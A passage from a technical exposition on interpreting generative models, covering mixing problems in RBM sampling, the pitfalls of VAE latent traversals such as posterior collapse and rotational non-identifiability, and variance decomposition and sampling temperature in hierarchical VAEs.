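A small RBM with 20 pixels and one hidden unit shows why. Its weights are equal, and its biases make the hidden unit equally likely to be on or off. Each pixel comes on with probability 0.88 when the hidden unit is on and 0.12 when it is off, so half of the RBM's pictures are mostly bright and half are mostly dark. For the chain to get from a bright picture to a dark one, the hidden unit has to turn off, which is likely only if about half the pixels go dark in the same draw. This switch happens about once in 43,000 iterations. An investigator who takes a picture every 1,000 iterations could easily collect ten bright pictures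 in a row and conclude that the RBM generates nothing else.

Weakening the weights so that each pixel comes on with probability 0.62 in one state and 0.38 in the other makes the model worse. The pictures are much noisier, but the chain switches about once every five iterations. *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues, 2012) describes the same trade-off during training. Early in training, the model spreads its probability widely, including over the space between modes, so the chain moves easily. As the model improves, it puts less probability between modes and the chain slows down. Investigators therefore need to be more careful about how samples are drawn as the model fits the data better.

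RBMs trained on real digits behave like the small RBM. Béreux, Decelle and colleagues (2024), in *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, trained an RBM on only the 0s and 1s in MNIST. Chains of 10,000 iterations rarely moved from one digit to the other, and the researchers estimated that proper sampling would take at least one to ten million iterations. *Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries* (2022) reports the same behaviour in an RBM with 400 hidden units, which generated runs of 0s or runs of 1s depending on where the chain started. An RBM that models all ten digits is easier to sample from, because the other eight supply intermediate shapes. Béreux and colleagues found the full set of digits much less clustered.

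A stuck chain makes a concept look narrower than it is. In the example with types A and B, a chain that starts near B and cannot cross to A produces only B, so the unit looks like a perfect detector of B. A chain stuck near A produces only A. Running more chains reveals that both types exist but doesn't correct the proportions. If the investigator starts ten chains from ten free samples, about nine begin at A and stay there. The clamped samples are then about 90% A, the same as the free ones, and the clamp seems to have had no effect. Only chains that cross back and forth many times give the correct 53%.

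In 2009, Erhan and colleagues took a sample every 100 iterations, but an RBM may need far more iterations than that to cross between distant modes. The one or two modes they found per digit unit are therefore best treated as a minimum.

### Sampling higher up

Chains tend to mix better in higher layers. Bengio and colleagues compared chains at the first and second latent layers of networks trained on MNIST digits and on photographs of faces. The first-layer chain stayed on the same digit, while the second-layer chain moved among several. On faces, a second-layer chain moved quickly from women to men through various expressions.

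To measure the difference, they drew 10,000 samples from each deep belief network, built a smooth density around the samples, and computed the log-probability of held-out test images under that density. The score rose from −244 with first-layer sampling to 138 with second-layer sampling for digits, and from 604 to 1,909 for faces. The measure is crude, but with differences this large, the second-layer samples probably do cover the data better.

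To explain this, Bengio and colleagues imagine a high-level latent that swaps black and white throughout an image. To get from an image to its negative one pixel at a time, the chain would have to pass through many improbable images that look like neither. Flipping the latent gets there in one step. If higher layers contain units that stand for whole factors, such as an object's identity, a small move in a high layer can make a large and plausible change to the image. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation, although they don't show directly that any particular unit stands for a factor.

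Samples made by clamping a unit in the first latent layer therefore deserve the most suspicion, because there the chain runs between that layer and the pixels. But moving to a deeper layer also changes the model that generates the samples. *Resolution and Relevance Trade-offs in Deep Learning* (2017) reports an experiment on a digit network with ten latent layers. The researchers ran 10,000 iterations of Gibbs sampling at each layer, from 60,000 random starts, and passed the results down to the pixels. Shallow layers gave varied digits, including some odd ones, while the deepest layer gave stereotyped digits. At both extremes the ten digits appeared unequally often, although they were equally common in the training data. Near-identical samples from a clamped unit in a deep layer may therefore reflect a model that produces little variety, a stuck chain, or a unit that represents something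 specific. Comparing them with free samples from the same layer helps to tell these apart, since a model that produces little variety will do so without clamping too.

Letting the network run without holding the unit on is also informative. In *Investigating the intrinsic top-down dynamics of deep generative models*, Tausani, Testolin and Zorzi (2025) trained a network on digits, without labels, using layers of 500, 500 and 1,000 latents. They worked out which top-layer state best corresponded to each digit, started the network there, and let it run for 100 steps, passing activity down to the pixels and back up each time. They classified every image with a separate classifier, which they had also trained to spot shapes that are not digits.

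The 0s and 1s stayed fairly stable, but several other digits faded into shapes that the classifier rejected, and random starting states quickly led to such shapes. In the 2006 network, the clamped label kept moving a random start towards a digit. The comparison is loose because the two networks were trained and run differently. Still, it suggests that a starting state alone may not keep a network producing examples of a concept, and that an investigator studying the concept should keep the unit clamped throughout.

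### Faster samplers

Running the chain for longer is the simplest remedy, but it can be too slow. Roussel, Cocco and Monasson (2021), in *Barriers and Dynamical Paths in Alternating Gibbs Sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, analysed several solvable models and found that alternating between the two layers is no more efficient than a standard method that proposes small changes to the data layer alone. They got better results by also proposing changes to the latents, provided the latents represented features that depend only weakly on one another.

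Béreux and colleagues make use of how well blurry models mix. They save copies of the RBM at several points in training, run a chain in each copy, and occasionally propose that neighbouring copies swap states. A rule for accepting swaps keeps every copy's distribution correct. A state stuck in one mode of the finished model can pass to an early copy, cross to another mode there, and return. For the same amount of computation, this method crossed between 0s and 1s more often than ordinary Gibbs sampling and the other methods they tried. It would also work with a clamped unit, as long as the unit stays on in every copy.

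In *Deep Tempering*, Desjardins, Luo and colleagues (2014) use depth in a similar way. They train extra latent layers on top of an RBM, let chains move freely at the higher levels, and exchange states between levels. In the long run, the method still samples from the original RBM.

Slow mixing remains an open problem in general. Gibbs sampling explores only the neighbourhood of its current state, and *Nonlocal Transition Kernel for Efficient Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2026) proposes a way to make long jumps in a single move. *Rapid mixing in positively weighted restricted Boltzmann machines* (2026) proves that the chain mixes quickly when no weight is negative, every nonzero weight exceeds some fixed minimum, and no bias is negative. This guarantee doesn't cover the 20-pixel machine, which has positive weights but negative biases, or a trained network in which some units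 turn others off. For those, an investigator has to check the mixing directly, by starting chains from very different images and seeing whether their samples come to look alike.

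## Moving one latent at a time: traversals in variational autoencoders

A binary unit can only be clamped on or off, but the latents of a variational autoencoder (VAE) are continuous, so an investigator can move one of them through a range of values and watch the picture change. The latents are independent under the prior, like the units in the top layer of a Helmholtz machine, so generating each picture takes a single down-pass.

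Researchers call a row of pictures made this way a latent traversal. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, reproduce a typical one, a row of faces in which the angle of the head changes. The row suggests that the latent encodes which way the face is pointing. Some latents do have an interpretation that simple, but for others a similar row can mislead, either because of how the investigator made it or because the model's axes do not line up with anything a person would name.

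### What a VAE learns

Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the VAE in 2013. For each image x, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent. Training then draws a value z = μ + σ·ε for each latent, where ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the image from these values. Writing the draw as a formula makes it possible to calculate how a small change in μ or σ would affect the reconstruction, so the encoder and decoder can be trained together.

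For each image, training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over the latents, p(x | z) is the decoder's distribution over images, and p(z) is the prior, usually a standard normal for each latent. The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term penalises the encoder for departing from the prior. The whole expression is the negative of the Helmholtz machine's free energy. A VAE trains both its encoder and its decoder on it, without a separate sleep phase.

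Because both distributions are normal, the penalty has a simple formula. Each latent contributes

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 contributes nothing to the KL term, because the encoder's output matches the prior and gives the decoder no information about the image. A latent with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 contributes about 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Making a latent more precise therefore lowers the total loss only when it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than it increases the KL term.

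Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced the beta-VAE in 2017. It multiplies the KL penalty by a number β, typically greater than 1. With β = 4, the latent above must improve the reconstruction by 9.2 nats instead of 2.3 to be worth using. The aim is disentanglement, where each latent responds to one feature of the scene and hardly at all to the others. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues note in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2022) that larger values of β give more disentangled latents but worse reconstructions.

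A beta-VAE does not always do better than a plain VAE. Ngo, Laabid and colleagues (2022), in *The Transitive Information Theory and its Application to Deep Generative Models*, compared several models on Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes with six known factors, including an object's size, shape and colour. On a score for how well the latents match these factors, a plain VAE got 64.8 and a beta-VAE got 58.6.

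### The choices behind a row of pictures

To make a traversal, the researcher picks a starting point in latent space, replaces one coordinate with a series of values, decodes each resulting point and lines up the images.

Researchers choose the starting point of a traversal in two main ways. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder*, set every latent except the one under study to zero, the mean of the prior. Bhalodia, Lee and Elhabian (2019), in *dpVAEs*, encoded a real image and changed one latent from its encoded value, so the row of generated images began with a reconstruction of the real one. Kleinman and colleagues published both kinds of traversal, which they call traversals of the prior and of the posterior.

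The starting point of a traversal matters when the effect of one latent depends on the value of another. Suppose a decoder draws stripes, with one latent for their angle and another for their contrast, and the stripes vanish when the contrast latent is zero. If every latent starts at zero, traversing the angle latent gives a row of identical blank pictures, even though that latent has an obvious effect in most images. Starting from an encoded image with strong stripes reveals the effect. But this shows only how the latent behaves near that image, so it is better to repeat the traversal from several encoded images.

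Published ranges also differ. Tu and colleagues used 100 values between −10 and +10. Bhalodia and colleagues moved the latent 5 standard deviations in each direction. Vemishetty and Arora (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, trained several VAEs to measure image generators. They rejected a fixed range of −3 to 3 because some latents had a standard deviation much smaller than 1. Instead, they set each latent's range by multiplying its lowest and highest values in a batch of 128 images by 1.5.

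The table gives the ends of the row under these conventions and two narrower ones. It compares two latents whose encoded means have standard deviations of 1 and 0.3, assuming the means are normally distributed around zero.

| Range | Ends of the row, SD 1 | Ends of the row, SD 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, −10 to +10 | ±10 | ±10 |
| Fixed, −3 to +3 | ±3 | ±3 |
| 5 standard deviations | ±5 | ±1.5 |
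| 2.5 standard deviations | ±2.5 | ±0.75 |
| Lowest to highest in 128 images | about ±2.6 | about ±0.8 |
| 1.5 times lowest to highest | about ±3.9 | about ±1.2 |

Traversing a latent over a wide range can make its gradual effect look like a switch. Suppose a pixel's brightness is the logistic function of a latent z, so it rises smoothly from 0.05 to 0.95 as z goes from −3 to 3. If 100 pictures are evenly spaced between z = −10 and z = 10, only 30 of them fall in that interval. The pixel is almost black in the first 35 pictures and almost white in the last 35. A standard normal latent falls outside −3 to 3 only about 0.3% of the time, so 70 of the 100 pictures use values of z that the model would hardly ever sample. Some of those values may also lie in regions of latent space that the encoder never uses.

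A traversal's range can also be too narrow, depending on whether the investigator compares it with the encoder's means or with the values drawn during training. The decoder trains on the drawn values, which include the encoder's noise. If a latent's means have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the encoder adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.95, the drawn values have a standard deviation of about 1. The decoder has then seen many values between −3 and 3, even though no encoded mean comes close to either end. A traversal over the range of the means shows how much the latent varies between real images, while one over the range of the drawn values shows what the decoder has learned to do with it.

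The step size matters less, but equal steps give unusual values a disproportionate share of the images. If seven images are spaced one unit apart from −3 to 3, only the middle three fall between −1 and 1, the interval that contains 68% of a standard normal latent's values. To focus on typical images, an investigator can space the values by probability instead, for example at the 10th, 20th, and so on up to the 90th percentiles, which are −1.28, −0.84, −0.52, −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.52, 0.84 and 1.28.

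The decoder outputs a distribution over images, so the investigator must also choose whether to show its mean or a sample from it. If a traversal raises a pixel's probability of being on from 0.5 to 0.6, the mean shows a slightly lighter grey, but a single sample shows only a pixel that is on or off. The mean is better for showing small effects, but it can contain things that no real image does. If the decoder can't determine an edge's exact position from the latents, the mean averages over the possible positions and shows a blurred edge, even if every training image is sharp.

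For some decoders, the only practical way to produce a picture is to sample it. Tu and colleagues, for example, used a PixelCNN, which samples pixels one at a time, each depending on the ones before it. Neighbouring pictures in the row then differ by chance as well as because of the latent. Using the same random numbers for every picture reduces the chance differences, and decoding several samples at each value of the latent shows how much chance variation remains.

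Papers usually show traversals for only some of the latents. Bhalodia and colleagues printed them for the five latents with the largest standard deviations, and Vemishetty and Arora chose some of the more meaningful ones from all their VAEs. Such selections are reasonable for showing what a model can do, but they are weak evidence about the latents left out.

### Checking that the latent is in use

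Many VAEs have latents that the decoder ignores. For these latents, the encoder returns roughly μ = 0 and σ = 1 whatever the image, a state known as posterior collapse. The investigator should check for posterior collapse before interpreting a traversal.

A latent has collapsed if its KL penalty, averaged over many images, is near zero. A larger value does not prove that the latent is useful. If the encoder output μ = 2 and σ = 1 for every image, the penalty would be 2 nats, but the latent would carry no information about the image.

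The other common check, proposed by Yuri Burda, Roger Grosse and Ruslan Salakhutdinov in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, catches that case. It counts a latent as active if the mean the encoder gives it has a variance above 0.01 across many images. This threshold is so low that, in a well-fitted model, a latent just above it carries less than a hundredth of a bit about the image, and its traversal may show no visible change.

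Tu and colleagues used this count on VAEs with 32 latents, trained on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. In the table, annealing means starting training with a small KL penalty and gradually raising it.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Total KL (nats) | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE without annealing | 88.79 | 1.10 | 2 |
| VAE with annealing | 88.91 | 2.12 | 6 |
| β = 0.9 | 89.42 | 5.48 | 27 |
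| β = 0.5 | 100.62 | 46.37 | 32 |

The models with 2 and 27 active latents have almost the same loss, so the loss is a poor guide to how many latents a VAE uses. Even if the 27 latents account for all of the KL penalty, they average only 0.2 nats each, which is little information.

The traversal of a collapsed latent looks different depending on the decoder. If the decoder ignores the latent and the investigator shows its mean, all the pictures in the row are the same. With the PixelCNN, Tu and colleagues got a row of varied characters with no trend along it, like random samples. Someone who expects the latent to have a meaning could easily see one in a few of those pictures, so it is a good idea to calculate the KL penalty first.

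They also tested the collapsed latents together. They picked a random point at a distance of 10 from the origin and moved towards it in 100 steps, changing all 32 latents at once. The character nearly always changed in a visible, orderly way. When they repeated this with the two active latents fixed at zero, so that only the 30 collapsed latents changed, they saw only random variation.

Some collapse means the objective is working as intended, because a latent should switch off when it improves reconstruction by less than its KL penalty. Adding more latents does not prevent collapse. Ngo and colleagues found that a VAE with 64 latents used 25 of them on MNIST digits, and that it still used 25 when they tried other totals above 25. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, VAEs with 8, 16 and 64 latents had 5, 7 and 4 active ones. Ngo and colleagues also found that the decoder's weights on collapsed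 latents go to zero, so they argue that reviving such a latent requires restarting the decoder.

Collapse can also happen because the decoder is powerful enough to model the data well without the latents. A PixelCNN can do this for images, as the network without hidden units did for digits, so training may leave the latents unused even when the samples are good.

### Why a single axis may mix several features

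Even if a latent passes these checks and its traversal changes the picture in a clear and repeatable way, it may not correspond to any one feature, because the prior has no preferred axes. The probability density of two independent standard normal latents depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes by any angle leaves it unchanged.

Take a model that draws a disc. Latent a sets its size and latent b sets its horizontal position, both in pixels:

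radius = 10 + 2a

centre = 32 + 5b

A second model has latents u and v, which are the first two turned by 45 degrees, so that a = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2. Its decoder therefore draws a disc with

radius = 10 + 1.41u − 1.41v

centre = 32 + 3.54u + 3.54v

The table gives the ends of each traversal, with the other latent at zero.

| Latent | Radius at −2 | Radius at +2 | Centre at −2 | Centre at +2 |
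|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 14 | 32 | 32 |
| b | 10 | 10 | 22 | 42 |
| u | 7.2 | 12.8 | 24.9 | 39.1 |
| v | 12.8 | 7.2 | 24.9 | 39.1 |

In the first model, one traversal changes only the size and the other only the position. In the second, raising u makes a disc grow and move right, while raising v makes it shrink and move right. An investigator who saw the traversal of u might conclude that u encodes an object coming closer.

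Yet the two models generate exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies. In both, the radius has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the centre has a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 5, and the two vary independently, so you couldn't tell the models apart from free samples, however many you drew. Rolínek and colleagues prove that if the prior is rotationally symmetric, rotating the encoder's whole output, noise included, and having the decoder undo the rotation changes neither the probability of the data nor the VAE objective. They illustrate this with a model of faces whose latents encode the direction of the face, skin brightness and hair length. After a rotation, each latent is a mixture of all three, but the reconstructions are as good as before.

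The second disc model still encodes the separate features. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes only the size. But a traversal that moves one latent at a time doesn't include that combination, and an investigator who doesn't already know what to look for can't pick it out from all the others.

This problem also arises with priors that aren't normal. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that nobody can identify the independent factors behind unlabelled data without assuming something about the model or the data. Any set of independent continuous latents can be converted to standard normals by matching percentiles, then rotated and converted back. The new latents have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, but each depends on several of the old ones. A decoder that first reverses these steps generates the same images, and since there are infinitely many rotations,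 infinitely many models fit the data equally well.

In one study, researchers trained thousands of models on data with known factors. According to Kleinman and colleagues' summary, there was no clear correlation between the statistics available during training and the models' disentanglement scores. So someone who trains many VAEs on unlabelled images cannot rely on the loss to pick the one whose traversals will be easiest to interpret.

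It may not even be clear which axes are right. Kleinman and colleagues point out that a colour can be described by its amounts of red, green and blue or by its hue, saturation and brightness, and that both descriptions use three numbers to cover the same colours. A latent that perfectly encoded the amount of red would look entangled to someone expecting hue, because traversing it would change hue and brightness together.

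### Why VAEs favour some axes anyway

Many published VAE traversals don't mix features at random, although by this argument alone they should. Rolínek and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in the encoder, which normally gives each latent its own σ and adds noise to each one independently. As a result, some choices of axes give a lower training loss than others.

In the disc models, for example, suppose the decoder tolerates errors of about 0.2 pixels in both the radius and the centre. In the first model, one unit of a changes the radius by 2 pixels, so the encoder can add noise of 0.1 to a. One unit of b moves the disc by 5 pixels, so the noise in b must be limited to 0.04. In the second model, noise in either latent disturbs both the radius and the centre, so the encoder cannot control the noise in size and position separately. Its best option is noise of about 0.052 in both latents.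 The reconstruction error is the same as in the first model, but the KL penalty is higher by about 0.37 nats per image, so training favours the first model.

In the first model, a and b change the image in orthogonal ways, meaning that their changes have no component in common. In the second model, u and v both move the disc to the right, so their effects overlap. Rolínek and colleagues show that the encoder's noise pushes the decoder towards making the latents' effects orthogonal. They compare this to principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. They consider the resemblance accidental, since designers probably chose independent noise to make the calculations easier.

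Principal directions can differ from the directions that produced the data. In the two-pixel model used earlier, z₁ brightens the left pixel and z₂ brightens both, so their effects overlap. A VAE with a linear decoder, trained on pictures from that model, would do best with two different latents. One raises the left pixel by 1.38 and the right by 0.85 per unit, and the other raises the left by 0.33 and lowers the right by 0.53. These generate the same pictures as the original latents. An investigator who ran traversals on this VAE would find a latent for overall brightness and one for contrast between the pixels, but not the latent that affects only the left pixel.

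Explaining away accounts for the preference. Given a picture, the original z₁ and z₂ have a correlation of −0.66, which an encoder with independent noise cannot represent. At best, its loss with the original latents is 0.28 nats higher per picture than with the new latents, which are independent given the picture.

A heavier penalty can go further and remove one of the features. In a linear VAE at its optimum, a principal direction keeps its latent only if the variance of the data along it exceeds β times the variance of the pixel noise. The two-pixel data have variances of 2.72 and 0.48 along their principal directions, and the noise has a variance of 0.1. With β = 1, the threshold is 0.1 and the VAE keeps both latents. Raising β to 5 raises the threshold to 0.5, so the contrast latent collapses. The VAE then generates pictures in which, apart from noise, the two pixels always brighten and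 darken together. Its one remaining traversal would look simple, but only because the model no longer represents the contrast between the pixels.

The mechanism also doesn't favour separating two features that affect the image equally. If one unit of a changed the radius by 5 pixels and one unit of b moved the centre by 5 pixels, the rotated model would have no higher loss than the original. Horizontal and vertical position are a likely case in real images. Moving a shape ten pixels right changes about as many pixels as moving it ten pixels up, if the shape is roughly as wide as it is tall, so a VAE could just as well learn two latents that move the shape along the diagonals.

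Rolínek and colleagues' result also describes the decoder only close to each encoded image, and it assumes that every latent is either precise or collapsed. A latent's effect can therefore be orthogonal to the other latents' effects around every image and still differ between kinds of images. This is another reason to repeat a traversal from several starting images.

### What extra information can settle

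Traversals can be ambiguous even when the images are very simple. Vemishetty and Arora trained VAEs on 1.4 million pictures of a single white shape on a black background, in which only the shape, its size and its horizontal and vertical position varied. They used plain VAEs, beta-VAEs and β-TCVAEs, a variant that penalises statistical dependence between latents, with 8 or 10 latents each. Some traversals changed nothing, some changed one feature and some changed several. Vemishetty and Arora also note that two latents can encode the same feature. The VAEs reconstructed the images well, but their latents did not match the features one to one.

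They had also tested whether the values of each latent followed a normal distribution, and in the β-TCVAE they describe in detail, all eight did. That test can't distinguish one choice of axes from another, because independent standard normal latents are still independent and standard normal after any rotation. Likewise, the latents u and v are as independent as a and b, so a penalty on dependence can't favor either of the two disc models.

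Labels for a small part of the data can help a model learn latents that match known factors. Ngo and colleagues trained a model with such labels, and on Shapes3D it scored 80.9 for how well its latents matched the known factors, compared with 64.8 for a plain VAE. This approach does not help when the purpose of the traversal is to discover features that nobody has labelled.

Training on pairs of images takes less supervision than training on labels. Kleinman and colleagues trained a VAE on pairs of scenes that shared the object's size and shape and the viewing angle, while the colours of the floor, wall and object varied independently. They divided the latents into a common block, which had to match across the two images, and a separate block for each image. After training, the separate blocks held 3.31 of the 3.32 bits needed to specify each colour, and the common block held essentially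 none. The common block held 2.73 of 3 bits for size, 1.98 of 2 for shape and 3.83 of 3.91 for viewing angle.

They also prove that, under idealised conditions, the method separates what the images share from what they don't. The researchers note that this guarantee covers only whole blocks of latents. An investigator can trust that moving a latent in the common block won't change the colours, but that one latent may still change both the object's size and the viewing angle.

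## Telling the latent's effect apart from what the other levels add

Traversals are harder to interpret in a model with several levels because each down-pass also samples the lower levels at random. A picture generated from one value of the top latent therefore includes details from those samples. If the picture shows a man with glasses, the glasses may have come from the top latent or from a lower level.

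The investigator draws a value for the top latent and generates ten pictures from it, drawing fresh values at every lower level each time. The ten pictures form one row of a grid, and each of the other rows uses a different top value. A feature that stays the same along each row but differs between rows comes from the top latent, and a feature that varies along a row comes from the lower levels. The rows need to be reasonably long. If the lower levels add glasses to 20% of faces whatever the top value is, about one in nine rows of ten pictures will contain no glasses by chance.

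### Measuring the latent's share

For a feature that can be measured, such as the slant of a digit, the grid also gives a number. It rests on the law of total variance:

Var(f) = Var(E[f | z]) + E[Var(f | z)]

Here f is the measured feature, z is the top latent, and E[f | z] is the average of f over all the pictures the model could generate from that z. The first term is the variance between rows, and the second is the average variance within a row. *Graph2TS* (2026), which describes a VAE for generating time series with a given structure, includes a short derivation. Each picture's difference from the overall average is its difference from its row's average plus the difference between that row's average and the overall average. Squaring and averaging gives the two terms and a cross term. The cross term is zero because the differences from a row's average themselves average to zero within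 the row.

Suppose an investigator generates rows of digits, each row sharing one value of the top latent, then measures the slant of every digit and rescales the results so that the total variance is 1. If the variance between row averages is 0.2 and the average variance within rows is 0.8, the top latent accounts for 20% of the variance in slant. With a share that small, single pictures are poor evidence of the top latent's effect. If two top values have average slants one standard deviation of the row averages above and below the overall mean, and slants within each row are normally distributed with variance 0.8, a single picture from each row will put the two values in the wrong order about 24% of the time.

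Short rows inflate the top latent's share of the variance. With five pictures per row, the variance of the row averages includes a fifth of the within-row variance, so it would be 0.36 instead of 0.2. A top latent with no effect would appear to account for 20% of the variance. To correct for this, the investigator divides the within-row variance by the number of pictures in a row and subtracts the result from the variance of the row averages.

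The share also depends on the feature. In a Helmholtz machine that has learned the 16 × 16 bars images perfectly, the top latent for orientation accounts for 73% of the variance in the number of vertical bars, but only 14% of the variance in whether a particular vertical bar is present. The share can even be zero for a feature that the latent clearly affects. Suppose a latent determines whether digits lean, and those that lean go left or right equally often. The average slant is the same in every row, so the latent accounts for none of the variance in slant. It accounts for 100% of the variance in how far the digits lean, regardless of direction.

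With more than two levels, the investigator can apply the law again to the within-row part, by fixing the second level as well and resampling only what lies below it. *A Variance-Decomposition Formula for Direct and Adjoint Monte Carlo Particle Transport Problems* (2026) does this along a sequence of random events, so that each event's term is the variance it adds, averaged over everything that came before it. *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) points out that the order of conditioning changes the individual terms but not their total. Starting from the top follows the order of a down-pass. Starting from the bottom can give the top latent no share of the variance, because the lowest latents may already contain all of its effect on the sample.

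### Fixing the top of a deep VAE

Researchers have applied this kind of resampling mainly to hierarchical VAEs, which have many levels of latents. In *NVAE*, Vahdat and Kautz (2020) trained one with 36 groups of latents at five scales on 256 × 256 photographs of celebrities. The groups at the top scale use an 8 × 8 grid, so each position covers a large part of the picture, and the grid doubles in width and height at each scale down to 128 × 128. A down-pass draws the top group from its prior. For each later group, a network uses the output of the groups above to compute a mean and a standard deviation for every latent, and the model draws the whole group at once. Going by the published settings, the model has about 6 million latents, of which 5,120, or less than 0.1%, are at the 8 × 8 scale.

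NVAE's encoder also infers the latent groups from the top down. It does this after a network has passed over the image without drawing any latents, and it reuses parts of the generative network. Earlier hierarchical VAEs inferred the levels from the bottom up, which made training noisy and led to weak use of the higher latents, according to *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025). Because NVAE infers the upper groups first, an investigator can take them from a real image and sample the rest from the prior.

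Vahdat and Kautz generated faces while fixing the samples at some of the top scales and resampling the rest. The 8 × 8 scale held most of the global structure, but the second scale still changed the eyes, hair colour, skin tone and face shape. The lower scales mostly added local variation. Resampling only the lowest one could still change the hair colour slightly, so the top scales don't entirely determine it.

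*Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images* (Child, 2020) reports a similar test on a model with 62 layers of latents, trained on another set of face photographs. Child inferred an image's latents from the lowest resolution up to a chosen one and sampled the rest from the prior. The first several layers, which hold less than 1% of the latents, almost completely determined the global features of the face.

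Both results come from looking at pictures, and neither paper calculates shares of variance. The results also depend on how the networks were built. Child measured how much information each layer of a 73-layer network carried. Removing certain shortcut connections left the top 45 layers with none, and a different method of enlarging the grids left the top 13 with none. This is posterior collapse affecting whole levels, so fixing the top latent in such a network would not change the pictures. Child's preferred design had no empty layers.

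### Sampling at reduced temperature

In Child's test, the latents from the prior were drawn at low temperature, which makes the top levels seem to determine more of the sample than they do. Lowering the temperature means multiplying the standard deviation of each normal distribution in the prior by a number t below 1. At t = 0.5, latents fall half as far from their means, on average, as they normally would.

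The effect on the variance is easy to calculate if the slant is the sum of a contribution from the top latent and one from the levels below, each proportional to the values drawn.

| Temperature at the top | Temperature below | Variance between rows | Variance within rows | Top latent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 20% |

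Lowering the sampling temperature at only the lower levels raises the top latent's share of the variance from 20% to 50%, although the model has not changed. Lowering it at every level keeps the share at 20% but removes three quarters of the variance, so the model's output looks much less varied than it is.

Researchers lower the temperature to get better-looking pictures, but Vahdat and Kautz note that this often reduces diversity as well as improving quality. In Child's random batches of faces, sampled at temperatures of 1.0, 0.85 and 0.60, the cooler faces are more regular. Lowering the temperature mainly suppresses rare features. If a model draws sunglasses only when a certain latent is more than two standard deviations above its mean, sunglasses appear in about 23 of every 1,000 pictures at full temperature, but in fewer than one in 2,000 at a temperature of 0.6. Someone who saw only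 the cooler pictures would conclude that the model had never learned to draw sunglasses.

Lowering the temperature also gives the network latents that ordinary sampling would essentially never produce, so cooler pictures are not just the best of the ordinary ones. A set of 1,000 independent standard normal latents almost always lies between 30 and 33 units from the origin, but at t = 0.6 the distance is about 19. The network can respond badly to these unfamiliar values. Vahdat and Kautz found that their model's normalisation layers, which rescale activity using averages stored during training, needed new averages at each temperature. After they recomputed the averages from 500 generated batches, the faces were better and more varied, especially at low temperatures. Some of the sameness in cooled samples can therefore come from the sampling procedure.

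In a grid, sampling the lower levels at low temperature removes much of their random variation, which makes it easier to see which way the top latent changes the picture. But any claim about how much the top latent determines, or about what the model can generate, needs samples at full temperature.

### Whether the higher levels need to hold anything abstract

Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models*, argue that the usual training objective does not favor putting abstract content, such as the identity of a digit, at the top of a hierarchy and details at the bottom, the arrangement people often expect. Their argument starts from a hierarchical VAE that maximizes the objective, so it generates exactly the data distribution and its encoder matches the true posterior. Encoding a real image then gives the same joint distribution of images and latents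 as a complete down-pass. So if someone encodes a real image into the bottom level alone, decodes it, encodes the result, and keeps going, every image in the chain is a correct sample from the data distribution. If the chain can get from any image to any other, it will eventually reproduce the whole distribution without using the levels above.

Zhao and colleagues checked this on a three-level VAE trained on MNIST digits. The pictures from the bottom-level chain looked about as good as those from full down-passes.

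The proof shows that the upper levels need not contain anything that the bottom level lacks, but it doesn't show that they are empty. The chain can skip them only if its encoder matches the true posterior of the bottom latents. That posterior depends on how probable each combination of those latents is, which the upper levels determine in a down-pass, so the encoder already accounts for what they would contribute. The chain also has to be able to move from one image to another. If the bars images had no noise, each would show exactly which bars were present, and repeated encoding and decoding would keep returning the same image. Child makes a related objection, that a bottom level may contain many thousands of latents and the chain may take unacceptably long to cover the distribution. He adds that real training may not reach the global maximum that the proof assumes, and leaves the apparent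 contradiction with his own results for future work.

A second argument, from Zhao and colleagues, is that the distributions used in most hierarchical VAEs restrict how far a model can organise its latents from objects to parts. The latents at each level follow a normal distribution given the levels above, with a single peak, but many real relations between a whole and its parts have several peaks. Some people write a 7 with a bar across the stem and others without, and few write half a bar. A normal distribution centred between the two would mostly produce half-bars, so a top latent for "7" has no simple way to leave the choice of bar to a single latent directly below it.

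In one experiment with a three-level model, researchers wrote each latent as its mean plus its standard deviation times a random number. They then redrew the random numbers at one level while holding those at the other two fixed. On MNIST and on photographs of house numbers, redrawing the top level changed nearly everything, while redrawing either lower level made only small local changes. The top level's share of the variance would be close to 100% here, yet the model had not separated digit identity from style, because the top level encoded both together. A high share therefore means that a level controls a feature, not that the level is abstract.

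Their alternative drops the hierarchy among the latents and makes them all independent under the prior. Some latents connect to the image through shallow networks and others through deep ones, on the assumption that abstract features need deeper networks. On MNIST, with two latents at each of three depths, the shallowest controlled stroke width, the next controlled the digit's width and tilt, and the deepest controlled mostly its identity. They made the image grids by stepping through the latents at one depth while sampling the others at random, so the grids also show where the separation fails. Choosing a large digit width made the model generate more 0s than 1s, because 0s are usually wide, so the deepest latents did not determine identity alone.

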